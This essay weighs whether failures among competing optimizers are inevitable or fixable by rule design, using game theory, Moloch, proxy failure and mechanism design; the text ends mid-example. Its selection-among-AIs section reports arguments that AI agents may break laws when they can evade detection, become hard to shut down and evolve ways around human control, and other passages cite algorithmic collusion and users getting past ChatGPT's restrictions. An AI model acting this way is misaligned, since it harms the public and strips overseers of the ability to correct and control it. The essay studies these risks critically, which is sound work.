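# Are Failures Among Interacting Optimizers Inevitable or a Design Choice?

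## What it means for interacting optimizers to fail

An optimizer is an agent that chooses its actions to raise some objective. Examples include a shop that sets prices for profit and an AI system that bids in auctions for a company. Most optimizers work among others, so what each one gets depends partly on what the rest do. Often this goes well, as when competing bakeries give a town cheap bread. But sometimes each agent does what is sensible for itself, and the group ends up with a result that every member likes less than another they could have had. This is how fishing fleets deplete a sea. In other cases the agents do well but their actions harm outsiders.

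Economists, game theorists and AI researchers disagree about why interacting optimizers fail. Some hold that the failures follow from competition itself, or from the fact that no agent can fully model the others. Others blame bad rules and point to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested agents produce a good outcome. A small example introduces most of the game theory terms needed to follow this disagreement.

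### Two sellers and one rating

Two sellers, A and B, offer similar goods on an online marketplace. Buyers cannot inspect the goods in advance, so they rely on the star rating. The rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly (here, quality). It is also a shared metric, because both sellers compete on it. Each seller chooses separately, and only once, whether to be honest or to game the rating by buying fake reviews. The table shows their earnings, with seller A's first.

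| | B is honest | B games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is honest | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A games | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is honest, A earns 3 by being honest and 4 by gaming. If B games, A earns 1 by being honest and 2 by gaming. Gaming earns A 1 more whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both game and earn 2 each, although both could have earned 3 by being honest.

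The result is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A seller who turned honest while the other kept gaming would drop from 2 to 1. Mutual honesty is not an equilibrium, since either seller could move from 3 to 4 by gaming. Welfare is the total value an outcome gives to everyone counted. If only the two sellers count, welfare is 6 when both are honest, 5 when one games and 4 when both do, so self-interest leads them to the outcome with the lowest welfare.

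This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. A does not have to assume anything about B, such as that B is rational or greedy. So neither better information about B nor more intelligence on either side would help.

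Real sellers can gain from gaming ratings. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied Amazon sellers who bought reviews through Facebook, and found that the purchases raised ratings briefly and caused a large increase in sales. After the buying stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that mostly low-quality products were involved. That last finding doesn't fit the table well. A seller of bad goods may prefer a market where everyone cheats to one where everyone is honest, because an honest rating would ruin its business. A seller with that preference faces no dilemma, because its interests are opposed to everyone else's.

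Suppose the marketplace now fines sellers it catches gaming, and let *f* be the expected penalty, which is the chance of a fine multiplied by its size. Gaming then earns 4 − *f* against an honest rival and 2 − *f* against a gaming one. Honesty earns 3 and 1 in those cases, so it is better in both when *f* > 1. Honesty is then the dominant strategy, each seller earns 3, and nobody pays a fine as long as the marketplace never fines honest sellers.

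A mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' reports or actions into outcomes and payments, and the rule-setter is whoever chooses and enforces those rules. Economists call a mechanism incentive-compatible when each agent does best by reporting truthfully or acting as intended, as the sellers do here once *f* exceeds 1.

The two conditions coincide only because of the numbers in the table. In general, the expected penalty has to exceed both the gain from gaming when the rival is honest and the gain from gaming when the rival games too. Suppose a lone gamer earned 3.5 instead of 4, and the expected penalty were 0.75. Against an honest rival, a seller would earn 3 by being honest and 2.75 by gaming. Against a gaming rival, the seller would earn 1 by being honest and 1.25 by gaming. Mutual honesty and mutual gaming would both be Nash equilibria, so the sellers could keep gaming indefinitely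 under a penalty large enough to sustain mutual honesty had they started there.

The US consumer-protection agency, the FTC (2025), warned companies in a template letter that a court could impose fines of up to $53,088 for each violation of its rule on consumer reviews. If a violation has one chance in a thousand of ending in the maximum fine, the expected penalty is about $53, and a seller who makes more than that from the violation can still expect to profit.

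Repetition can also sometimes keep sellers honest, without a rule-setter. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* of another, and that both sellers follow a strategy called "grim": stay honest until the other cheats, then cheat forever. Honesty earns 3 a round, while cheating earns 4 once and 2 in every later round. Honesty is at least as good when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2. John Nash observed in comments on a draft of Flood's report that grim is an equilibrium strategy when the game repeats indefinitely. But it requires each seller to notice when the other has cheated, which they won't if the fake reviews are convincing.

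### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The two sellers illustrate one way a group of optimizers can fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways, based on what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objective. Two players who win or lose as a team share an objective, while two runners who each want the gold medal have opposed ones. Driving is the standard example, since it is safe for everyone to keep left or for everyone to keep right, but not for some to do each. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one on the American practice of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Either rule works if both drivers follow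 it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the experimenters built in the conflict, the rate doesn't indicate how often such failures would happen on a real road.

Conflict is failure among agents whose objectives differ but leave room for mutual gain. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome in such a setting that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that somebody could do better without anybody else doing worse. Lawsuits, wars and an overfished lake can all qualify. The outcome when both sellers game also qualifies, because both would do better if both were honest.

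When A games and B stays honest, the outcome (4, 1) is on the frontier, since every alternative leaves A worse off. It therefore isn't conflict under this definition, even though B does badly and the sellers' total is 5 when it could have been 6. Calling it a failure requires adding up welfare across agents or appealing to fairness.

Collusion is cooperation that benefits the agents at the expense of others, with or without an explicit agreement. The classic example is firms jointly keeping prices high. After German gasoline stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the algorithms had adapted to collude. If they are right, this happened without anyone needing to agree to it or even intend it.

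More capable agents help with some kinds of failure more than others. Agents that share a goal will tend to coordinate better as they get better at communicating and at predicting each other. Conflict and collusion arise from the agents' objectives, and Hammond and colleagues warn that greater capability may make the outcomes worse.

### Whose welfare counts

The earlier table also describes two sellers if "honest" is relabeled "keep the price high" and "games" is relabeled "undercut". Two sellers who both keep prices high earn 3 each, and two who undercut each other earn 2 each. A lone undercutter takes the customers and earns 4. Because the numbers are the same as before, undercutting is dominant and both sellers end up with 2.

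But now most people would call that a success, because the sellers have failed to form a cartel and buyers get low prices. Suppose low prices are worth 3 to the buyers. Competition has then destroyed 2 units of welfare if we count only the sellers, but created a net 1 if we also count the buyers. Whether the outcome is a failure depends on whose welfare we count, and the sellers' payoffs don't determine that.

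The same holds for repeated play. The grim strategy that could keep two sellers honest could also keep two firms from cutting their prices, at the same threshold of 1/2. Whether a rule-setter should help agents cooperate or try to stop them depends on who else is affected.

In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Both confess, and both do worse than if they had kept silent. The outcome is a failure for the robbers, but the prosecutor set the terms and separated them to get this result.

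It can also be hard to predict whether outsiders will gain or lose. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a study of fake reviews on Amazon, distinguishes two ways the reviews hurt buyers. They steer buyers to worse products, and they lower trust in ratings, so buyers pass over good products. Both effects can also help buyers, because sellers who cannot stand out through their ratings face more pressure to compete.

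Some definitions avoid these questions by being narrower. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) counts only cases where an agent's behavior hurts its own outcome because of what other agents do. On that definition, a profitable cartel has not failed, even if its customers are worse off. Any claim that failure is inevitable or avoidable must therefore specify whose welfare counts.

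### Three meanings of "inevitable"

It also has to come with a meaning for "inevitable". People use the word for at least three claims of very different strength:

- Some failure will occur somewhere in any complex system.
- Failure will occur under the rules that arise by default.
- Failure will occur under every feasible set of rules.

The claim about complex systems owes much to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that complexity makes failures inevitable and that extra safeguards add complexity, so they may create new kinds of accident. His argument concerns systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) agree that these features raise risk but find his conclusion too pessimistic.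 They object that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Designers can also remove hazards or loosen the coupling, as air traffic control does by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart.

The objection seems right within its scope. And even if Perrow is correct that there will be "some accident, some day," that leaves open how often failures happen and how bad they are, which is most of what someone choosing between two sets of rules would want to know.

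*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) is the best-known statement of the claim about default rules. Hardin, an ecologist, wrote that the logic of the commons "remorselessly generates tragedy". He imagined a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herdsmen use it and, once it is full, each extra cow brings its owner 1 unit of benefit but does 2 units of damage to the grazing, which all ten bear equally. The owner bears 0.2 of the damage and comes out 0.8 ahead, while the group as a whole loses 1. Every herdsman has the same incentive, so they all keep adding cows.

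Thirty years later, Hardin (1998) wrote in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* that the original essay's weightiest mistake was omitting the word "unmanaged". Under scarcity, ruin is inevitable in an unmanaged commons, but a managed one may work or fail depending on the details. Hardin's encyclopedia entry for Econlib gives the example of some English villages that protected their pastures by "stinting", which limited each herdsman to a fixed number of animals. With "unmanaged" added, the most famous argument for inevitable failure describes what happens when nobody sets rules, which is compatible with the view that failure is a design choice.

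The claim about every feasible set of rules is much stronger, and whether it holds depends largely on which rules count as feasible. It looks false for the two sellers, since any expected penalty above 1 fixes the problem. But suppose the marketplace catches one gamer in a hundred and no seller can pay a fine of more than 50. The expected penalty is then at most 0.5, so gaming stays dominant under every fine the marketplace could collect. Some other rule might still work, such as accepting reviews only from confirmed buyers, which makes fakes more expensive to produce. To show that failure is inevitable in the strong sense, one has to rule out that option and every other feasible rule, including those nobody has thought of yet, which usually takes something like an impossibility theorem.

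The cost of preventing gaming also matters. Moving the sellers from mutual gaming to mutual honesty raises their joint earnings from 4 to 6. If the policing costs 3, the sellers as a group would be better off without it. Whether gaming then counts as a failure depends on whether one compares it with an ideal world or with the best achievable result, and on whether the buyers' interests count.

The dispute is mostly about the claims on default rules and on all feasible rules, which are easy to confuse. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models acted as competing firms. Severe collusion occurred in half of the runs without governance and in 5.6% of those with enforced rules, while a written ban alone brought no reliable improvement. In this experiment, failure was common by default, but one feasible set of rules removed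 most of it. Those who call failure a design choice still need to explain who would write such rules outside a laboratory, and why.

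## The case that failure is inevitable

There are three main arguments that failure is inevitable. The first starts from the limits on what any agent can know about the others, the second from the disadvantage that agents face in competition when they hold back, and the third from the effect on a population when its worst-behaved members spread fastest.

### Every agent works from a simplified picture

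Manheim begins with the fact that any agent, human or machine, acts on an incomplete model of its surroundings. Even in poker, a tidy game with fixed rules, the part left out grows quickly. In Texas Hold'em each player has two private cards, and everyone shares five on the table. Two players can face about 2.8 trillion combinations of cards, and a third player multiplies that roughly a thousandfold, all before anyone bets. A bet then reveals something about the bettor's cards, unless the bettor is bluffing. So each player needs a model of the others, including their models of that player.

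Manheim then invokes a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which says that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If the system is more complex than the model, control will be imperfect. Optimization makes this worse. A learned model is least reliable in situations unlike those it learned from, and an agent that optimizes hard pushes the system into exactly such situations. When several agents do this at once, each one also changes the system that the others learned about. Manheim concludes that failures are "in some senses unavoidable" and sorts them into five kinds:

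- **Accidental steering:** Several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. Two simple pricing programs on Amazon once reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost more than $23 million.
- **Coordination failure:** Agents clash although their goals are compatible. Scientists who all want research to advance compete for a fixed pool of grants, and the effort they put into applications doesn't go into research.
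- **Adversarial optimization:** One agent exploits the gaps in another's model. The energy company Enron legally manipulated prices in an electricity market whose optimization rules it knew. Owners of power plants can do this through the timing of maintenance.
- **Input spoofing and filtering:** One agent feeds another false evidence or hides true evidence. Fake reviews are an example.
- **Goal co-option:** One agent gains control of a system that another runs on or relies on, and uses it to change what the other does.

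Accidental steering can happen even among agents who all want the same thing, so good intentions are not enough to prevent it. In Manheim's threshold model, each agent chooses a level of activity and treats that level as its metric. The agents' shared goal rises by their total activity if that total is at or below a threshold, and falls by the total if it is above the threshold.

Suppose there are ten agents and the threshold is 50. If each chooses 5, the total is 50 and the goal gains 50. If each chooses 6, the total is 60 and the goal loses 60, even though each agent's own metric is a fifth higher. If only one agent chooses 6 and the other nine stay at 5, the total is 51 and the goal still loses 51. Manheim compares this to groups fishing in separate regions. Each group can see its local fish, but the whole population collapses once the combined catch is too large.

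The failure depends on the agents not seeing the total. Suppose all ten are at 6, but they can now see the total and adjust one at a time. The first agent does best by stopping, which lowers the total to 54. The second can then cut from 6 to 2, which lowers the total to 50 and restores the goal's gain to 50. Seeing the total is less useful if everyone reacts at once. All ten would stop, each would then notice room for 50 units, and all ten might try to fill it. A quota of 5 each avoids this and works even if no agent can see the total. Since the agents share the goal, none has a reason to break the quota.

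Whoever sets the quota has to know something about the threshold, and Manheim points out that people often discover such limits only by crossing them. But rough knowledge is enough to get most of the benefit. A rule-setter who knows only that the threshold is at least 40 can set quotas of 4, and the goal gains 40 instead of 50.

Manheim makes the much stronger claim that coordination "can in general be considered impossible", citing a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. The theorem shows only that almost any voting rule with three or more possible outcomes will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting preferences. The ten agents all want the same thing, so they have no reason to misreport. Large groups also coordinate in practice, as when drivers across a country keep to the same side of the road.

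The point about imperfect models is correct, but control based on an imperfect model can still be very good. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable without modeling the room's air currents. A program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reached superhuman play in two-player no-limit poker without coming close to fully solving the game. Every model leaves something out, but whether the losses are large depends on how much the omitted part matters, which varies from system to system.

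Manheim is less pessimistic about remedies than the language about impossibility suggests. Designers can make an agent choose at random among its better options instead of always taking the top one, which makes accidental overshooting less likely but doesn't stop others from exploiting the agent. They can also sometimes formally guarantee safe behavior, as one group did for self-driving cars, where the physics of collisions is well understood. Manheim thinks such methods might allow many of these failures to be "mitigated, though not eliminated". This makes failure inevitable only in the weakest of the three senses, that some failure will occur somewhere.

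The argument also applies to fewer failures than it seems to. Manheim's definition of failure excludes profitable collusion, and if the German gasoline stations did collude, better models of each other might have helped them do it sooner. Limited models also don't explain why the two sellers with the star rating buy fake reviews, since they would do so even if they understood their situation perfectly.

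### Whoever keeps a value loses to whoever drops it

The best-known argument about cases like the sellers' comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. His *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) takes the name of an ancient god from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for systems that produce results nobody inside them wants.

One of the examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farm that switches its filter off saves $300 and loses $1, so it earns $999 while the others drop to $699. Every other farm has the same incentive to switch off its filter.

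So far, the fish farm example has the same structure as Hardin's pasture. Alexander goes further by asking what happens to an owner who keeps the filter on out of conscience. In a sufficiently competitive industry, that owner's rivals can use their extra profit to cut prices or expand, and the conscientious farm eventually closes. Alexander also imagines rats on an island that has filled up. Some of them give up making art to spend more time looking for food, slightly fewer of them die in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. In both cases, those who sacrifice a value to compete displace those who keep it. Once all the survivors have made the same sacrifice, the value is gone and the sacrifice no longer gives any of them an advantage.

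This is a harder problem than the prisoner's dilemma, where two decent sellers could refuse to buy fake reviews and earn 3 each. In Alexander's version, decent sellers go out of business and someone else takes their place, so replacing greedy people with kind ones would only delay the outcome.

Alexander names four things that have kept this process from making the world much worse already: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. If a plantation's coffee gets too bad, its buyers will leave, and if it treats its workers too badly, they will leave too. Alexander expects technology to weaken these protections. If the plantation finds a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers ill, it can keep selling to them as long as they don't know the cause. If it buys robots that pick coffee, it no longer needs the workers. That leaves only coordination,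 and Alexander doubts that governments can be relied on to provide it, because politicians and officials are competing too. Alexander hopes for a "Gardener", a power that pursues human values and has no rivals.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a point-by-point rebuttal, objects that one-off dilemmas are rare and that people who meet repeatedly tend to cooperate. The lake example partly supports this. Under the grim strategy, all the farms abandon their filters once anybody cheats. A farm then earns $700 a month for as long as the arrangement lasts if it keeps its filter on, or $999 once and nothing afterward if it cheats. Keeping the filter on is at least as good if the chance of another month is about 30% or higher, which is an easier condition than the two sellers faced. But one cheat costs each of the other farms only $1 out of $700, and no owner could tell that from an ordinary bad month.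 The other 999 owners are also unlikely to ruin their own lake to punish one cheat. With a thousand farms, somebody probably has to inspect the filters.

The rebuttal is more convincing about how intense competition is. Firms have to give up everything except profit only under perfect competition, where no firm earns more than it needs to survive. The conscientious fish farmer can hold out for a while, earning $699 a month when one rival cheats and $600 when a hundred do. The farmer earns nothing once 700 cheat, and loses $299 a month if all 999 do, which will force the farm to close even if no rival cuts prices. But real firms often earn more than they need to survive, and rivals sometimes stop competing. PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com merged in 2000 while they were trying to destroy each other, partly because both feared that a financial crash would put them out of business first.

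Some of the rebuttal's other examples of cooperation are less reassuring. In one, a cartel of companies that made cathode-ray tubes, the bulky picture tubes in old televisions, cut production together as demand fell. The manufacturers escaped the trap, but their customers may have paid higher prices as a result.

*Moloch*, a blog post replying to Alexander, considers how the effects of competition depend on what it takes to win. Competition can't drive any value to zero if success requires some of each, just as a restaurant with wonderful food still needs to avoid poisoning people. But if success only requires having the most of one thing, everything else is at risk. Alexander's coffee plantation moves from the first situation to the second when its customers can no longer tell what is making them ill.

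The best reply is probably that people have foresight. Evolution works only with what did well in the past, while people can see a shortage or a race to the bottom coming and change the rules before it arrives. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* makes this point against Alexander's comparison of capitalism to evolution. Alexander can answer that seeing a trap doesn't get anyone out of it. That is true of the single fish farmer but less true of the thousand farmers together, because they can pay for an inspector.

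### Selection among AI systems

Foresight helps less if the process runs too fast for people to follow, or if nobody is really choosing the outcome. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes this case for AI. Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, doesn't try to predict how future systems will work. Instead, the argument relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified for natural selection, none of which mentions genes:

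- **Variation:** Individuals differ in their traits.
- **Retention:** Later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** Some variants spread faster than others.

Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance, and differences in how widely each variant spreads. Companies and armies will adapt agents to their own purposes and give them different constraints. Developers build new systems from the code, data and designs of old ones, and people copy the agents that work best.

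Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. It may rarely do so, but it will do better when breaking the law is useful. The company that owns it grows, and others imitate the design. Similarly, if one AI is easy to switch off and another is so embedded in a company's operations that switching it off would be disruptive, the second is more likely to still be running in ten years. This can happen even if nobody wants a lawless AI and the AI has no desire to spread.

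Suppose honest agents leave one copy each per generation and cheating agents leave an average of 1.2. If cheaters start as 1% of the population, they pass 99% after 51 generations. That could take centuries for animals, but Hendrycks thinks AI systems could eventually go through many generations in minutes.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be "selfish", meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. This definition is very broad. Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument more briefly, also includes AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. It is plausible that AIs that are selfish in this sense will spread, but the steam drill also replaced workers and would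 count as selfish too, so further argument is needed to show that the result would be a catastrophe. An agent that breaks the law when it can get away with it is more worrying.

The calculation with the cheaters also contains assumptions, which the Price equation makes visible. Hendrycks cites this equation as the general mathematical description of how traits change under selection. Let *z* be 1 for a cheater and 0 for an honest agent, let *w* be the number of copies an agent leaves, and let *W* be the average of *w*. Then the change in the share of cheaters over one generation is:

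Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*W*

The first term measures selection and is positive when cheaters leave more copies than honest agents. The second term measures how the trait changes in copying, where Δ*z* is the average difference between an agent and its copies. The calculation above set this term to zero, which means that a cheater's copies always cheat.

Suppose instead that developers check new copies and correct one in ten of the cheating ones. A cheater now leaves 1.08 cheating copies (1.2 × 0.9). The average agent leaves 1 + 0.2*p* copies, where *p* is the share of cheaters. These are equal when *p* is 0.4, so cheating settles at 40% of the population. If developers correct more than one in six, cheating dies out. Hendrycks argues that retention requires only some similarity between one generation and the next. Evolution needs no more retention than that, but how far a bad trait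 spreads depends on how reliably that trait carries over.

Correction may be difficult. Hendrycks expects AIs to evolve ways around human efforts to control them, and checks that catch only clumsy cheating will let subtle cheating spread. So the one-in-six figure is a minimum that could become harder to reach over time.

The 20% advantage is also an assumption. Fitness depends on the environment, which for AI agents includes the law. Hendrycks's example of an agent with weak constraints is one that risks getting caught whenever the fines are smaller than the profits. If the expected fine is larger than the profit, that agent behaves just like an honest one. A penalty larger than the cheaters' advantage makes the first term negative, and selection then works against cheating. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore holds only if regulation is absent, weak, or easy to escape.

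The assumption about variation is harder to dispute. Even if most agents were copies of a few models that all met the same safety standard, leaving little dishonesty for selection to act on, a little could be enough. The cheaters in the example started at 1%, and they could have come from a single developer who ignored the standard. Hendrycks likewise argues that responsible developers can build safe AIs and still lose to someone who doesn't. A standard that isn't enforced, or that applies only in some countries, doesn't solve this problem.

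Hendrycks's evidence that competition is already eroding safety comes from the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned their own methods and performed far better, but their developers understand them less well. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had found ways around its restrictions. This history is good evidence that developers will trade transparency for performance, the kind of sacrifice Alexander describes, but weaker evidence that selection produces selfish AIs. Hendrycks also discusses web browsers, where selection seems to have helped people. Users could tell that Internet Explorer was slow, unstable and insecure, and they had other browsers to choose from, so they abandoned it.

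Hendrycks treats the outcome as likely rather than certain, and allows that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could thwart natural selection. He also proposes remedies, including better motivations for AI agents, constraints on what they can do, and institutions that encourage cooperation. He is therefore arguing that failure is likely under the default rules, and he doubts that anyone will change them in time.

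### Why measures drift away from goals

Most competitions select on something measurable, which may be only loosely related to what anyone wanted. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, offer a general theory of this problem, which they call proxy failure. Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials afraid of plague offered 1 cent for every rat's tail. Residents handed in thousands, but tailless rats began to appear in the city, perhaps because people had released them to breed, and some residents started farming rats. When the program ended, the breeders released their stock and the rat population surged.

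John and colleagues give three reasons why a rule-setter usually can't reward the goal directly. Many goals can't be observed. Hanoi, for example, had no way to keep a continuous count of its rats. No measure can allow for every future situation. And anyone who has to choose consistently between options needs to rank them, which in practice means reducing everything that matters to a single scale.

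An imperfect proxy comes under pressure when agents' rewards or survival depend on it and there are ways to raise it without serving the goal. John and colleagues think that complex systems nearly always contain such ways, and that they are often easier than honest work. Agents don't need to look for them deliberately, because random variation will eventually produce them and selection will spread them. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath showed this in a model of academic research, where laboratories that publish more train more of the next generation of scientists. No scientist in the model changes methods in response to incentives, but careless methods still take over because they produce more papers.

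In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018), Oliver Braganza, who co-developed the theory of proxy failure, models how far this process goes. He represents the proxy and the goal as two directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how much a practice that purely pursues the proxy contributes to the goal. At 0 degrees, the proxy is perfect. At 60 degrees, each unit of effort put purely into the proxy still yields half a unit of the goal. At 90 degrees it yields nothing, and beyond that it does harm.

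Agents in the model repeatedly choose how hard to work, given how their rivals are doing. Those who score badly on the proxy risk being eliminated and replaced by slightly altered copies of the winners. But the agents also care to some degree about the real goal, as a scientist may care about finding things out. Despite the paper's title, corruption settles below its maximum, at a level that depends on how much information the proxy carries and how strongly the agents care about the goal. The later version, *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022), drops "inevitable" from its title and reports that the agents' own motivation can hold back a selection pressure that would otherwise make them chase the proxy completely.

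This differs from Alexander's argument, in which anyone who cares about something besides winning eventually disappears. But the result comes from a simulation, and Braganza chose the strength of the agents' motivation. How strong it is among real scientists or bankers is an empirical question. Braganza also finds that a system can get stuck, with agents who want to serve the goal more than competition allows. Many scientists dislike the journal impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, but it remains in use.

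John and colleagues likewise call proxy failure an "inherent risk" and write that pressure on a proxy does not guarantee its failure. Some proxies are physically hard to fake. Others inflate but remain useful, as when every student's grades rise but the better students still get the better ones. Much also depends on whether a bad measure hurts the rule-setter. A company that gives bonuses for the wrong thing may lose to a competitor that rewards the right thing, so competition among rule-setters can limit the damage from competition among agents. A public institution with no rival can keep a failed measure for decades.

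## The case that failure is a design choice

The arguments for inevitability are mostly about what competing agents will do under given rules. Mechanism design starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that produce it. Maskin's *Mechanism Design* (2007), a lecture for the Nobel Prize he shared with Leonid Hurwicz and Roger Myerson, calls this the "engineering" side of economic theory. Its central claim is that in many settings such rules exist even if every agent is selfish.

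A seller who knew which buyer valued a painting most could sell it to that buyer. But usually only the buyers know how much they value it, and they may have reasons to lie, so the rules of the sale have to give them a reason to tell the truth.

### An auction in which honesty pays

Suppose three bidders want an item that is worth 10 to A, 7 to B, 4 to C and nothing to the seller. The total welfare of the seller and all three bidders is highest when A gets the item, and the price only moves money from A to the seller.

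In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose A values the item at 10 and B values it at 7. A would gain nothing by winning with a bid of 10, so it has to bid less, and how much less depends on its guess about B's bid. If A bids 6.5 and B bids 6.8, B gets the item and welfare is 3 lower than if A had won.

*Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) proposed that the highest bidder should still win but pay only the second-highest bid. Suppose bidder A values the item at 10 and the next-highest bidder values it at 7. If everyone bids honestly, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3.

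To see that honesty is a dominant strategy, take any bidder, let *v* be its value for the item, and let *p* be the highest bid among the others. The bidder can't change *p*. Winning earns it *v* − *p* and losing earns it 0, so it does best by winning whenever *p* is below *v* and losing whenever *p* is above *v*. A bid of *v* has exactly that effect. Any other bid can go wrong in one way:

- Underbidding makes a difference only when *p* lies between the bid and *v*. The bidder then loses an item that it could have bought at a profit. If A bids 8, it still wins and still pays 7. If it bids 6, it loses the item and its gain of 3.
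- Overbidding makes a difference only when *p* lies between *v* and the bid. The bidder then wins but pays more than the item is worth to it. If B bids 9, it still loses. If it bids 11, it pays 10 for something worth 7. C would lose 6 by doing the same.

Honest bidding would no longer be best if the winner paid the third-highest bid instead of the second-highest. Honest bids would set the price at 4, and B could then bid 11, win, pay 4 and gain 3.

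The proof doesn't assume that the other bidders are honest, or even sensible. This greatly weakens Manheim's argument from imperfect models, at least for this auction, because bidders don't need to model each other. They only need to work out what the item is worth to them, which Vickrey considered a major advantage. The argument from selection is also weaker here. Honest fish farmers go out of business because polluters earn more, but under Vickrey's rules a bidder never earns more by lying.

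### Paying for the harm to others

A pays 7 because that is what its presence costs the others: without A, B would have had an item worth 7. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended this idea in the early 1970s to almost any joint decision, and economists call the result the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Each agent reports how much every option is worth to it. The rule-setter picks the option *c* with the highest total reported value, and agent *i* then pays

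*p*ᵢ = maxₓ Σ *v*ⱼ(*x*) − Σ *v*ⱼ(*c*)

where *v*ⱼ(*x*) is the value that agent *j* reports for option *x*, and both sums run over every agent except *i*. The first sum is the most the others could have had if *i* had been absent, and the second is what they get with *i* present. The payment is therefore, as Singh and de Raaij (2026) put it in *The VCG Mechanism*, the "harm" that the agent causes everyone else.

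Suppose three fish farms, North, East and South, are deciding whether to build a shared treatment plant. After each farm's share of the building cost, the plant would be worth 50 to North and 20 to East, while South would lose 40. The total is 30, so the plant goes ahead. East and South together would lose 20 from the plant, so they wouldn't build it without North, and North pays 20. East and South pay nothing, because the plant would go ahead without either of them.

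South might try to block the plant by claiming it would lose 80. The reported total would then be −10, and nobody would build the plant. But South would have to pay 70 to avoid a loss of 40, because it would owe the combined benefit that North and East lost through its report.

The general proof substitutes the formula for *p*ᵢ into agent *i*'s payoff, *v*ᵢ(*c*) − *p*ᵢ. The payoff becomes the total value of *c* to everyone, including *i*, minus the most that the others could have had without *i*. The agent can't affect the subtracted amount, so it can raise its payoff only by raising the total, which the rule-setter already maximizes if the agent reports honestly. *VCG Mechanisms* (Levin, 2009) describes the result as each agent receiving exactly what it adds to the group. North receives 50 − 20 = 30, and the group's total is 30 with North and 0 without it.

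The mechanism still leaves South 40 worse off, because it maximizes the total and doesn't compensate losers. North's payment of 20 also has to go somewhere, and returning it to the farms could give them a new reason to lie. Novikov (2026) notes in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* that VCG payments don't balance in general.

When the rule-setter is the buyer, it may have to pay well above cost. Singh and de Raaij give the example of buying a route across a network in which a different agent owns each link. The cheapest route uses two links, which cost their owners 30 and 40, and the best route that avoids them costs 90. Under VCG, the buyer pays the two owners 50 and 60, a total of 110 for a route that costs 70 to provide.

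### The revelation principle

The obvious way to ask a question often gives people a reason to lie. In Maskin's main example, an energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety, and their rankings of the fuels depend on whether they care more about the present or the future.

| | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
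| Present matters more | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas |
| Future matters more | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

The authority wants to give both of them their first or second choice, which means oil in the "present" case and gas in the "future" case. Alice and Bob know which case they are in, but the authority doesn't. Suppose it asks them and flips a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both cases, so she always answers "future". Bob always prefers oil, so he always answers "present". The authority therefore flips a coin every time and picks the right fuel half the time.

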